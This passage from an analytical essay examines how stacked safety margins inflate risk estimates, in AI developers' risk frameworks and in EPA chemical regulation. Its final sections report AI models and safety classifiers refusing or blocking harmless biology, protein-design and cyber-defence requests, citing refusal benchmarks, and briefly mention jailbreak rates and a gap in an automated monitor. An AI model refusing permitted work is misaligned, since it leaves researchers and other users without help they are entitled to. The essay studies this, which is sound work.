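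A weak model also provides little evidence about the other layers. If it couldn't have caused a catastrophe, a year without one doesn't show that the safeguards work. Safeguards can be faulty for a long time before anyone notices. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the *Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are automated monitors. The company's rating for one category of chemical and biological risk worsened as a result.

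### Acting on expected progress

Anthropic's policy also has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

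This is a sensible use of a warning threshold, because safeguards take time to build. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, said it was plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but if they had crossed the threshold, Anthropic acknowledged the warning almost four months late.

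A safety buffer runs out sooner when AI progress speeds up. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal data estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At the estimated rate, a buffer designed to cover six months of progress at the earlier pace would last about three months.

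Including expected progress in a risk estimate corrects for the delay between an assessment and the time new safeguards are ready. It adds caution only if the company assumes more progress than it expects. A release committee needs to know whether the estimate includes only this correction or added caution as well. If the company has already chosen its safeguards to suit next year's models, a committee that adds a year of progress to the risk estimate counts that year twice.

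Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can.

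### Too confident or too burdensome

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies are nowhere near cautious enough. They write in their own names, in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They reviewed five safety frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025. No company stated how much remaining risk it would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. The companies listed and planned for only the dangers they could foresee.

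Collman and colleagues criticize OpenAI's 2023 framework because it let staff investigate and overrule an alarm but gave them no way to detect a dangerous model that the tests had wrongly cleared. Suppose tests miss 20% of dangerous models and flag 10% of safe ones. Staff recheck only the flagged models, clearing 90% of the safe ones but also 10% of the dangerous ones. The false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the miss rate rises from 20% to 28%. They conclude that a company that can't detect such misses should make highly conservative decisions afterwards, which in effect means requiring a large margin for release.

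They want companies to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They suspect that companies avoid this because honest figures would make them look reckless. They also believe that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, but say that readers needn't agree with this to see the weaknesses in the frameworks. Some of their points are out of date. Google DeepMind now says that its decisions include a margin for the limits of its evaluations, and Anthropic now rates its overall risk, though in words rather than numbers.

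The opposite complaint is that overlapping requirements are disproportionate to the risk. In the earlier example, a company that multiplies three margins must make its safeguards about four times as strong as its own 95% target requires. The number of companies affected also matters. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the AI Act's threshold for training computation could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier. Mehta adds that heavy compliance costs can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and that strict rules can slow useful research or lead people to do it in secret.

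These complaints mostly concern different errors, and both can be valid for the same company. For the model with a best estimate of 1 in 100,000, multiplying the known risk by 27 still leaves the estimate nearly four times too low if the company has overlooked a route to catastrophe with a chance of 100 in 100,000. If there is no overlooked route, the same multiplication blocks a model that met the company's target. So Collman and colleagues have a strong case for including overlooked dangers, but larger margins on the known ones are a poor way to do it. A separate estimate for what the company may have missed would be partly a guess, but the committee could see it, argue about it and count it once.

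### Buffers modelled on bank capital

Banking regulators make margins explicit. Under Basel III, the international standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and more of it against riskier assets. Mehta proposes similar safety buffers for AI. Instead of holding capital, a company would take precautions such as isolating a model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or commissioning independent audits. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, where there are fewer rules, and Mehta suggests extending it to public releases later.

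Three measures would determine the size of the buffer:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the effective computation used in training by two scores from 0 to 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It gives more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access.
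- The Alignment Robustness Score measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

A model with a high damage score, few weighted testing hours or a low robustness score would need a larger buffer. Mehta's provisional weights for access range from 0.2 for testers who can only send the model requests to 1 for those who can examine its internal workings. If both groups were equally independent, 1,000 hours of testing by the first group would count as 200 hours, which is less than 300 hours of testing by the second group would count for.

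The damage score is the product of its inputs, so caution in each input compounds. Suppose a model has 100 units of training computation, an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.2, so its damage score is 10. A cautious assessor who uses 150, 0.7 and 0.4 gets 42. Mehta would attach confidence intervals to the inputs, which would let a regulator apply one margin to the score instead of a separate one to each input.

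Multiplying factors can also hide danger when one of them is close to zero. A very capable model in strict isolation would have almost no reach, so its damage score would be close to zero however badly it might behave if it got out. This is much the same problem as relying on a model's weakness. Mehta proposes setting a minimum reach score for highly capable models and recalculating the damage score whenever a company connects the model to more systems.

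Companies would have reason to choose inputs that make their systems look safer, as banks have done with their risk models. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank can't use its own model to bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach that would set a similar floor. If the tables gave a damage score of 40 and regulators adopted the banks' percentage, a company that calculated 10 would have to use 29.

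The buffers would grow when AI capabilities advance quickly across the industry and shrink when progress slows. A coordinating body would publish an index of the pace. It could depart from the index, but would have to explain its decisions either way. Most margins companies now use have no procedure for removing caution once the reason for it has gone. Because the index would cover the leading companies together, it could also reveal the accumulation of risk that comparisons of marginal risk overlook.

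Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its balance sheet, but nothing equivalent exists for an AI model's capabilities. Central banks can lend to banks whose buffers run out, but nobody could offer a comparable rescue after a misaligned system had spread. Ratios and tiers might therefore give false assurance by making rough guesses look rigorous. Mehta treats the three measures as provisional and would test them in pilot exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model by an insider, before anyone relies on them to set a buffer.

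## What stacked estimates did in chemical regulation

American chemical regulators in the 1980s added caution at every step of a cancer assessment, and nobody reported the total, whereas a bank reports its capital buffer as a figure that anyone can compare with the rule. Nichols and Zeckhauser write that the EPA's administrator and political deputies rarely saw a range of risks or the most likely one. Staff usually gave them a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk almost certainly did not exceed. Most officials knew that this figure tended to overstate the risk, but far fewer knew how many separate choices had raised it.

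### From the factory to the tumour

To assess a chemical, EPA staff estimated how much of it got into the environment, how much of that reached people, and how much cancer each unit of exposure would cause.

Emissions were the easiest part to estimate, but assessors still made cautious assumptions about them. They often assumed that plants ran at full capacity, though few did. They also assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, when the average dye lasted less than a third of that. In the late 1970s, the EPA prioritized benzene emissions from maleic anhydride plants because of estimates about five times higher than its final ones.

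A computer model then predicted how the pollution would spread. For the maleic anhydride plants, the EPA used weather data from Pittsburgh, where, it said, conditions that keep pollution near the ground are common. The industry repeated the modeling with local weather for each plant and suggested that the EPA's figures were more than 50% too high on average. To calculate the "maximum individual risk", assessors imagined someone who spends their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

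The choices with the largest effect on the estimate came last. Most evidence on cancer came from rodents given very high doses or from heavily exposed workers, so assessors had to guess how risk changed with dose at the much lower doses the public received. The EPA used a model in which a single molecule can cause cancer and, at low doses, halving the dose halves the risk. In most other models, risk falls faster than dose, so the EPA's model often gave estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher. Staff then used the steepest slope that the data could not rule out at 95% confidence, which usually doubled or tripled the estimate. They also counted benign tumours along with malignant ones and used results from the most sensitive strain of animal.

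They also had to convert mouse doses into equivalent human doses. They could match doses per kilogram of body weight or per square metre of body surface. A 70 kg person weighs about 2,300 times as much as a 30 g mouse, but surface area grows roughly as weight to the power of two-thirds, so the person has about 176 times the mouse's surface. Under the surface rule, a person therefore reaches the mouse's level of risk at a dose about 13 times lower than under the weight rule. For rats, the factor is about 6. Studies of chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either rule, and the EPA chose surface area.

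| Step | Cautious choice | Effect on the estimate, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Early figures for benzene from maleic anhydride plants | About 5 times the final figures |
| Emissions | New dyes last 40 years | More than 3 times the average life |
| Exposure | Pittsburgh weather for every plant | More than 1.5 times, according to the industry |
| Dose-response | Risk proportional to dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times other models |
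| Dose-response | Steepest slope at 95% confidence | Usually 2 to 3 times the best fit |
| Dose-response | Scaling by surface area | About 13 times for mice, 6 for rats |

These figures come from different substances, so their product doesn't describe any actual assessment. But if one chemical's assessment combined the benzene plants' emission and exposure figures, a doubled slope and the mouse conversion, its estimate would rise about 195-fold (5 × 1.5 × 2 × 13) before anyone chose a curve. Only part of that increase is known to be error. The EPA corrected the fivefold overestimate of emissions, but the factor of 13 is the ratio between the results of two conversion rules, either of which might be right.

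For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, such unresolved choices made the highest estimate 35,000 times the lowest. The lowest used a rat study, a nonlinear curve and scaling by weight, while the highest used a mouse study, a linear curve and scaling by surface area. Surface scaling accounts for a factor of about 13, which leaves about 2,700 for the curve and the choice of animal. The EPA's standard practice was to take the cautious option each time.

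### The totals at Superfund sites

Under Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, the EPA wanted the cancer risk left after a clean-up to fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. It also wanted no more than 5% to 10% of the people exposed to face a risk above that goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that the agency's guidance compounded cautious assumptions and so required far more protection than those goals did.

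*Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998) reports that New Jersey's environmental agency estimated the risk from chloroform in soil at 8.3 in a million, using upper-bound values for three exposure factors. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws the inputs at random, gave a 95th percentile of 0.95 in a million, almost nine times lower. That gap is close to the factor of 8 expected from three equally uncertain lognormal inputs with a σ of 1. It also affects the decision, because the simulated figure falls just within a limit of 1 in a million that the agency's figure exceeds.

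*Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi et al., 1997) examined 141 Superfund sites. The EPA's cautious values for contaminant concentration, length of exposure and ingestion rate produced risk estimates 27 times higher than mean values did, equivalent to multiplying the risk by about three for each input. With mean values, more than 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where the EPA could choose whether to order one. Some of that increase was intentional, because the EPA meant to protect people whose exposure was well above average.

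A case study printed with the National Research Council's 1994 report found a far larger gap. The EPA had estimated a cancer risk of 1 in 10. With several of the agency's assumptions replaced, the estimated risk at the nearest home was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

Poulter also cites a contrasting 1994 study by Roy Smith, who followed the EPA's Superfund guidance and got estimates close to the 95th percentile of his simulations, about where the agency wanted them. His result is compatible with the others because assessors often used high values for some inputs and typical values for others, such as body weight and lifespan. The final estimate overshoots when assessors are cautious about many inputs, or about the most uncertain ones.

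Some caution came from the scenario rather than the numbers in the formula. According to the GAO's *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (1993), testimony from Congress's audit office, the EPA generally assumed that people might one day live on the contaminated land. A simulation of soil intake can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

### The wrong substance first

Inflated estimates waste money, but Nichols and Zeckhauser worry more that uneven caution ranks risks in the wrong order. In their example, substance B is half as dangerous as substance A but looks worse because assessors overstate its risk more. If the two are substitutes, such as competing pesticides, banning B pushes users towards A, which is more dangerous.

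Applying the same rules to every substance doesn't solve this. If the rule is to use the results from the most sensitive animals, for example, a chemical looks worse the more groups of animals a laboratory tests. Suppose the results for different groups vary independently around the same median, with a σ of 1. The highest of two results is typically 1.7 times the median, and the highest of eight is typically 4 times. A chemical tested on eight groups can then look more than twice as dangerous as an equally harmful one tested on two.

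Ignorance has a similar effect. In the debate over air bags, people considered a factor of two between estimates very large, because they had reliable counts of road deaths. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100, which left much more room to choose a high one. New products are also at a disadvantage, because assessors must guess how people will use them, while the risks of the older products that the new ones would replace often go unassessed.

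Nichols and Zeckhauser's main example is lead in petrol. In 1985 the EPA decided to tighten the limit sharply. It estimated that this would reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous blood lead levels by 150,000, and possibly prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. The benefits were at least three times the costs. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

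The EPA had estimated the two risks differently. For benzene, assessors started from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million, including Turkish shoemakers who used it in their homes. They extrapolated in a straight line down to the few parts per billion in ordinary air and applied the result to the whole American population. For lead, they counted only effects that studies had documented near current levels of exposure. They left out children whose exposure was below the official danger level, although many studies suggested harm at about half that level. They also left out women, nonwhite men and men outside the ages of 40 to 59, for whom the evidence was weaker.

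The lead rule survived the objection. Even the cautious estimate was fewer than four cancer cases a year from benzene at service stations. Further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene overall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters by filling up with leaded petrol.

The lead case shows how lopsided a comparison can be, but this did not change the decision. For broader evidence, Nichols and Zeckhauser cite a review by John Morrall, who found that health regulations, which in practice meant cancer regulations, tended to cost much more per life saved than safety regulations. That fits their argument, although public fear of cancer could produce the same pattern.

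### Averages in the estimate, caution in the decision

Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report a range of estimates with the probability of each, and officials to base most decisions on the expected value. Suppose scientists see a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. Agencies at the time would have used the higher figure. The expected value is 1.9 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the higher figure and almost twice the most likely one.

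Comparing upper bounds can even lead someone to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose one chemical definitely carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, while another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second looks worse judged by upper bounds alone, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first.

If a million people used the first chemical, about 100 a year would get cancer. The second would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing 1,000 cases and would otherwise cause none. Some people would still choose the first, because they consider one large disaster worse than the same number of scattered deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that it is worse, but argue that even if it is, officials should give disasters more weight when they decide and leave the probability estimates unchanged. Similarly, a homeowner may pay $200 to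 insure against an expected fire loss of $100 without overestimating the chance of a fire.

This puts the caution in one place, where others can see and dispute it. It also removes a reason for officials to make hidden adjustments. Nichols and Zeckhauser expect officials who know the estimates are inflated to start discounting them, and each may use a different discount.

They present full use of expected values as a long-term goal. For some steps, such as extrapolating from animals to people, scientists knew too little to assign probabilities objectively and would have to rely on expert judgement. In the meantime, assessors could model exposure more realistically, use all the animal results instead of only the highest, and change how they fitted the curve, which might halve the overestimation.

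### The defence of plausible conservatism

The risk researcher Adam Finkel gives the fullest defence of the EPA's approach in Appendix N-1 of the 1994 report by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. He calls the policy "plausible conservatism". When uncertainty makes some error unavoidable, the policy favours spending too much over leaving people in danger, but it does not specify how much money society should spend to save a life.

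An industry group compared the EPA's estimates to an inflated guess of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. Finkel replies that travellers want an inflated guess, since most would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late for a flight. If a traveller considers each minute late k times as bad as each minute early, she does best on average by allowing enough time to be punctual with probability k ÷ (k + 1). The 95th percentile is therefore right for someone who considers lateness 19 times as bad as earliness.

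Setting five independent lognormal inputs at their 95th percentiles produces an estimate with a 1 in 8,500 chance of being too low. By the same formula, this estimate suits someone who considers underestimates about 8,500 times as bad as overestimates. An assessor who began with a ratio of 19 to 1 therefore ends up acting on a far more extreme preference without choosing it.

The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* discusses a related argument that Talbot Page made in 1978 about whether to regulate. If wrongly clearing a dangerous substance is 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one, restricting a substance is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. Page thought that for many environmental risks, the first error was enough worse than the second to justify regulating on a reasonable doubt about safety. But he used the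 probabilities as estimated. His argument therefore supports a low threshold for action, which is compatible with Nichols and Zeckhauser's remedy, and gives no reason to inflate the estimate as well.

Finkel also argues that assessments include only the dangers someone has thought of. Unsuspected routes of exposure, or chemicals that make each other more harmful, would add to the risk. In a 1989 article, he gave the example of chemicals that evaporate from hot tap water while people shower, which assessments commonly ignored. Assessments also treated people as no more varied in their susceptibility than inbred laboratory rodents. Finkel concedes in the appendix that surprises could also reveal a lower risk. Collman and colleagues worry about similar omissions in AI companies' frameworks, but in both cases such omissions are a poor reason for raising the figures for known risks.

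His objection to adding the caution later is stronger. Officials can't choose a sensible margin unless someone has explored the bad but plausible cases they are trying to guard against. Multiplying every central estimate by the same factor would be too cautious for some chemicals and not cautious enough for others. Central estimates are also often medians or most likely values, which can be well below the mean.

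Finkel's appendix proposes that where science can't settle which model is right, the EPA should list the models that knowledgeable scientists find plausible and use the one that tends to give the highest risk estimate. The agency would describe the full uncertainty in the model's inputs and let officials openly choose how cautious to be. It would check the results against real data where possible and tell readers that they lean high. To limit misordering, it would hold the level of caution roughly constant and produce separate central estimates for ranking. It would replace a cautious model with a less cautious one only on persuasive evidence, reflected in a general scientific consensus.

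### The reply in Appendix N-2

Other committee members answered in Appendix N-2, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious models as a starting point but opposed making caution a test for any model that would replace them. They argued that this test sets too high a standard for new science and discourages the research that might meet it.

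Under the EPA's standard assumptions, the upper bound on the cancer risk from formaldehyde at 1 part per million was 1.6%. Scientists then measured how much formaldehyde reached the DNA in the relevant tissue. Measurements in rats reduced the upper bound to 0.28%, and later measurements in monkeys reduced it to 0.033%, 48 times lower than the original estimate.

They also argued that if an assessment produces a single number, whoever picks its cautious assumptions effectively decides the policy. They preferred to give officials a distribution. In their version of the airport problem, the traveller learns that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a 10 to 30 minute delay and a less than 5% chance of taking over an hour. She can then decide for herself when to leave.

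The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both want the uncertainty disclosed. When a chemical is either harmless or dangerous depending on which of two theories is true, both would report the separate possibilities to officials, not just an average, though Nichols and Zeckhauser would still base the decision on the average. The committee could not agree on how the EPA should choose and replace its standard assumptions, so it recommended neither principle.

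Finkel's policy would limit compounding in the numbers by having officials openly choose one level of caution for the whole set. Compounding would continue in the models, because the agency would still make a cautious choice each time. Perchloroethylene's curve, scaling rule and test animal are all choices between scientific assumptions, so if experts found the cautious option plausible in each case, the policy would still lead to the estimate at the top of the 35,000-fold range. Appendix N-2's distributions could avoid this, but only if scientists were willing to say how likely each model is.

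### Checking the estimates against data

The Superfund studies compared one calculation with another. They mostly tested assumptions about exposure and didn't show whether the EPA was right about how strongly each chemical causes cancer. Finkel's 1989 article describes several attempts to check the agency's methods against measurements, and the results were more favorable to the EPA.

Researchers at Harvard concluded that the linear curve was not unduly cautious on average. For many chemicals, the best-fitting curve was steeper at low doses than at high ones. Other studies found that the models of how pollution spreads often underestimated concentrations, especially over complicated terrain. For about two dozen substances, including vinyl chloride and chromium, scientists had reasonably reliable data on both animals and people. One group found that cautious extrapolation from the animal data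 agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancer seen in people.

That last comparison is the most direct, but clear human data exist mainly for substances that cause enough cancer to show up in a study. Chemicals whose risk the animal tests greatly overstate may never cause a detectable number of human cases, so they are likely to be missing from the comparison. Finkel points to a bias in the other direction, since the human data tend to come from small groups of relatively healthy workers.

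Sampling error alone also makes potency estimates very uncertain. Suppose 5 of 50 rats develop tumours. The observed rate is 10%, but the exact 95% interval extends to 22%, so the EPA's practice of using a slope two or three times steeper than the best fit is not excessive. Extrapolating to low doses magnifies the uncertainty. Finkel's appendix cites a finding that random error in a typical animal study can leave a chemical's potency uncertain by five orders of magnitude at 90% confidence. If that uncertainty is lognormal, σ is about 3.5, just high enough for the mean to exceed the 95th percentile. For such a chemical, the upper bound on potency is not conservative compared with the mean, although the bounds on better-known inputs, such as body weight, still are.

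Exposure estimates were often too high, particularly where assessors did not collect local data when they could have. The evidence that potency estimates were equally inflated is much weaker.

### What regulators changed

By 1989 the EPA had begun to lower some of its official estimates, generally by a factor of about 10. It cut its estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee, ninefold. Researchers at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences then analysed the uncertainty as a whole. According to Finkel, they showed that an agency wanting to stay at the 95th percentile might well have raised the estimate by a factor of 1.5, which would make it 13.5 times the EPA's new figure. Finkel's appendix suggests that changing one assumption had removed several margins at once, because the old model used cautious inputs while its replacement used central values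 or values whose caution nobody had assessed.

In May 1997 the EPA issued a policy that accepted Monte Carlo analysis and similar methods if assessors supplied adequate supporting data. These methods address compounding directly because they let an official choose a percentile of the final risk instead of a cautious value for each input. Poulter writes that the agency planned to keep using the technique mainly to estimate exposure, which left the most uncertain step, estimating the response to low doses, largely unchanged. She also warns that simulations usually assume independent inputs, and that their complexity can hide assumptions from the public. Assessors may also end up disputing an input's distribution instead of its value.

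For effects other than cancer, regulators typically set a reference dose by dividing a dose that caused no observed harm by several uncertainty factors, often 10 each. In 2002 an EPA review panel recommended capping the product of these factors at 3,000 and avoiding setting a reference dose for any chemical that needed the full factor of 10 in four or more areas of uncertainty.

The cap reduces the total only a little. Three factors of 10 and one of 3 multiply to 3,000. If each factor is the 95th percentile of an independent lognormal error with a median of 1, a combined factor of about 63 would give 95% confidence. Some of the difference between 63 and 3,000 may be correction rather than caution, because people may typically be more sensitive than the test animals, which would put the median of the animal-to-human error above 1. The advice not to set a dose may do more good than the cap,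 because an agency that follows it takes a large number of stacked factors as a sign that it needs better data.

### Worst cases in court

The law an American agency is applying partly determines how much caution it may put into an estimate. The Clean Air Act has long required standards for air pollutants to leave "an ample margin of safety". In 1987 a federal court held that the EPA could account for the limits of scientific knowledge by setting a standard below the level it had found to be safe.

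A 2023 case about whales had the opposite outcome. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to judge whether lobster fishing in federal waters was likely to jeopardise the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 368 remained. The data were poor. From 2010 to 2018, the Service knew of two deaths or serious injuries from entanglement that definitely originated in the United States, but it could not trace most entanglements to any country and believed that most deaths went unseen. It resolved such doubts in the whale's favour and concluded that the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 right whales a decade. It used worst-case values to project the population over five decades, and acknowledged that the projections "very likely overestimate the likelihood of a declining population". The first set of restrictions would have cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years.

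The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Service in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*. Ginsburg (2023) wrote for the court that the Endangered Species Act requires agencies to judge what is "likely", and that they may not use worst-case scenarios or pessimistic assumptions to favour one side. The Service had relied on a sentence in a 1979 congressional report about giving species the benefit of the doubt. The court (D.C. Circuit, 2023) threw out the Service's opinion as it applied to the two fisheries and sent the restrictions back for reconsideration.

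The ruling interprets one statute, so it doesn't directly forbid caution under a law that requires a margin of safety. Lawyers still expect it to have wider influence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle* says the decision has "legs". *Turning Tides*, a critical commentary in a law journal, argues that it restricts the government's ability to protect endangered species.

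President Trump cited the case in an executive order of 23 May 2025, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It tells federal agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. Staff must also document uncertainties, including how these carry through any model they use. Critics in Congress accused the administration of disguising political interference as scientific reform (Office of Rep. Tonko, *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science*, 2025). The order puts senior appointees in charge of enforcement, so its effect depends largely on what they consider overly precautionary.

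The order does not define "highly unlikely" either. Few people would use the phrase for an input at its 95th percentile, so an agency could defend each of five such inputs separately and still multiply them into an extreme estimate. The requirement to document how uncertainty carries through the model is better suited to revealing this compounding, because it applies to the whole calculation.

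## What excess caution costs in AI deployment

Industry paid for much of the caution in American chemical regulation, whereas excess caution by an AI developer mainly hurts people with harmless questions, who get a worse answer or none at all.

### From a doubt to a blocked question

Anthropic added classifiers in May 2025 to block dangerous uses in real time because it had doubts about Claude Opus 4. It already knew from an early prototype that such filters can be too strict. The prototype resisted jailbreaks well but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. According to Anthropic, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

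Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a much broader filter. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might try to misuse them. The classifiers therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users still got an answer, so a false alarm hurt them less than a refusal would have.

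*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for content that the classifier blocks even though it is very likely harmless. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models in cybersecurity as well.

Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Biologists would have had to wait either way, so they lost little, and everyone else got the model sooner.

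On 7 August, Anthropic released a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The retraining taught the classifier to tell harmless requests from risky ones more accurately, so part of the original margin had been making up for a crude filter. Better filters can reduce both false alarms and misses. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a filter built for biology wrongly blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins, while a general-purpose filter blocked 11.3%. The specialised filter also stopped more of the harmful output.

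### How often safeguards block harmless requests

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts harmful and harmless requests together, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Most sessions also have nothing to do with biology or hacking, so a biologist could trigger the filter almost every time despite the low overall rate. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that it triggered at the start of essentially every session, even when he typed "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

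Several groups have measured false alarms directly. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on acceptable biology questions, many of them close to dangerous subjects. The harmless requests in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) were protein-design tasks involving human proteins with no biosecurity flags. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents routine tasks adapted from published research. In cybersecurity, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used requests that student teams had made while defending live systems in a competition. Anthropic reports its own figures in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5.

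| Test | Harmless sample | Share refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sensitive but acceptable prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Fable 5.1: 0% to 0.34% |
| Marshall and colleagues | 144 biology questions, ten tries each | Most models: under 2%. Claude Opus 4.7: 21% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 47 protein-design requests, five tries each | 13 of 19 models: 6% or less. GPT-5.5: 58%. Claude Opus 4.7: 77% |
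| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 routine research tasks, three tries each | 7% to 74% across 16 set-ups |
| Campbell and colleagues | 2,390 cyber-defence requests | Three models from 2024: 12% overall |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of one sample of harmless prompts and 77% of another, so a false-alarm rate means little without a description of the sample. The first sample, from Marshall and colleagues, included plenty of general biology, and Opus 4.7's mistakes clustered in questions close to dangerous subjects. The second, from Weidener and colleagues, covered only protein design, which is closer to what the safeguards target. It also had only 47 prompts, and asking each one five times does little to make up for that.

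In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 refused between 0.01% and 0.59% of harmless prompts. These rates are so low partly because Anthropic ran the test with the production classifiers switched off, so it measured only one of the safety layers that users encounter. The finished product, by contrast, had launched with almost all biology blocked.

Some of the routine tasks in the study by Wintermute and colleagues are dual-use, meaning that the same work could serve medicine or weapons, and a developer could reasonably choose to refuse them. But nearly every set-up refused the routine tasks more often than 46 others in which the researchers had hidden a real hazard, which is harder to defend. For example, one routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research, and the word "toxin" can set off a filter. One hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein,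 and only inspecting the attached file would show that it is toxic. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model began reasoning about the task, and making such a filter stricter mostly blocks more requests that contain alarming words.

The cyber figures are dated, and Campbell and colleagues' automatic method for detecting refusals overcounts them. In a sample that people also checked, the method labelled 50% of responses as refusals, while the people labelled 35%.

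### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a model receives 10 million biology requests a month and 100 of them, or 1 in 100,000, come from people who want to cause serious harm. A filter misses 5% of the harmful requests and stops 1% of the harmless ones. It then stops 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so 99.9% of the requests it stops are harmless. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, about half of the requests it stopped would be harmless.

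Extra caution gets steadily more expensive. Suppose that each time the developer tightens the filter, the miss rate halves and the false-alarm rate doubles.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Extra harmless requests stopped for each extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 95 | 100,000 | 1,050 (compared with no filter) |
| 2.5% | 2% | 97.5 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
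| 1.25% | 4% | 98.75 | 400,000 | 160,000 |

The average in the last row is about 4,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, which doesn't show how little the final tightening achieved. A developer deciding whether to tighten the filter needs the figure in the last column.

### How many false alarms are worth it

Let R be the loss from letting one harmful request through, divided by the loss from blocking one harmless request. The first tightening in the table is worthwhile if R is above 40,000, and the second if R is above 160,000. More generally, when harmful requests are rare,

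largest acceptable rise in the false-alarm rate ≈ R × share of requests that are harmful × fall in the miss rate.

To estimate R, suppose a blocked harmless request costs its sender $1 in lost time and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If one in a million missed requests leads to a catastrophe, each miss has an expected cost of $1 million, and R is 1 million. The developer should accept a rise of up to 25 percentage points in the false-alarm rate to cut the miss rate from 5% to 2.5%. If only one in 100 million missed requests leads to a catastrophe, R is 10,000 and the acceptable rise is 0.25 percentage points.

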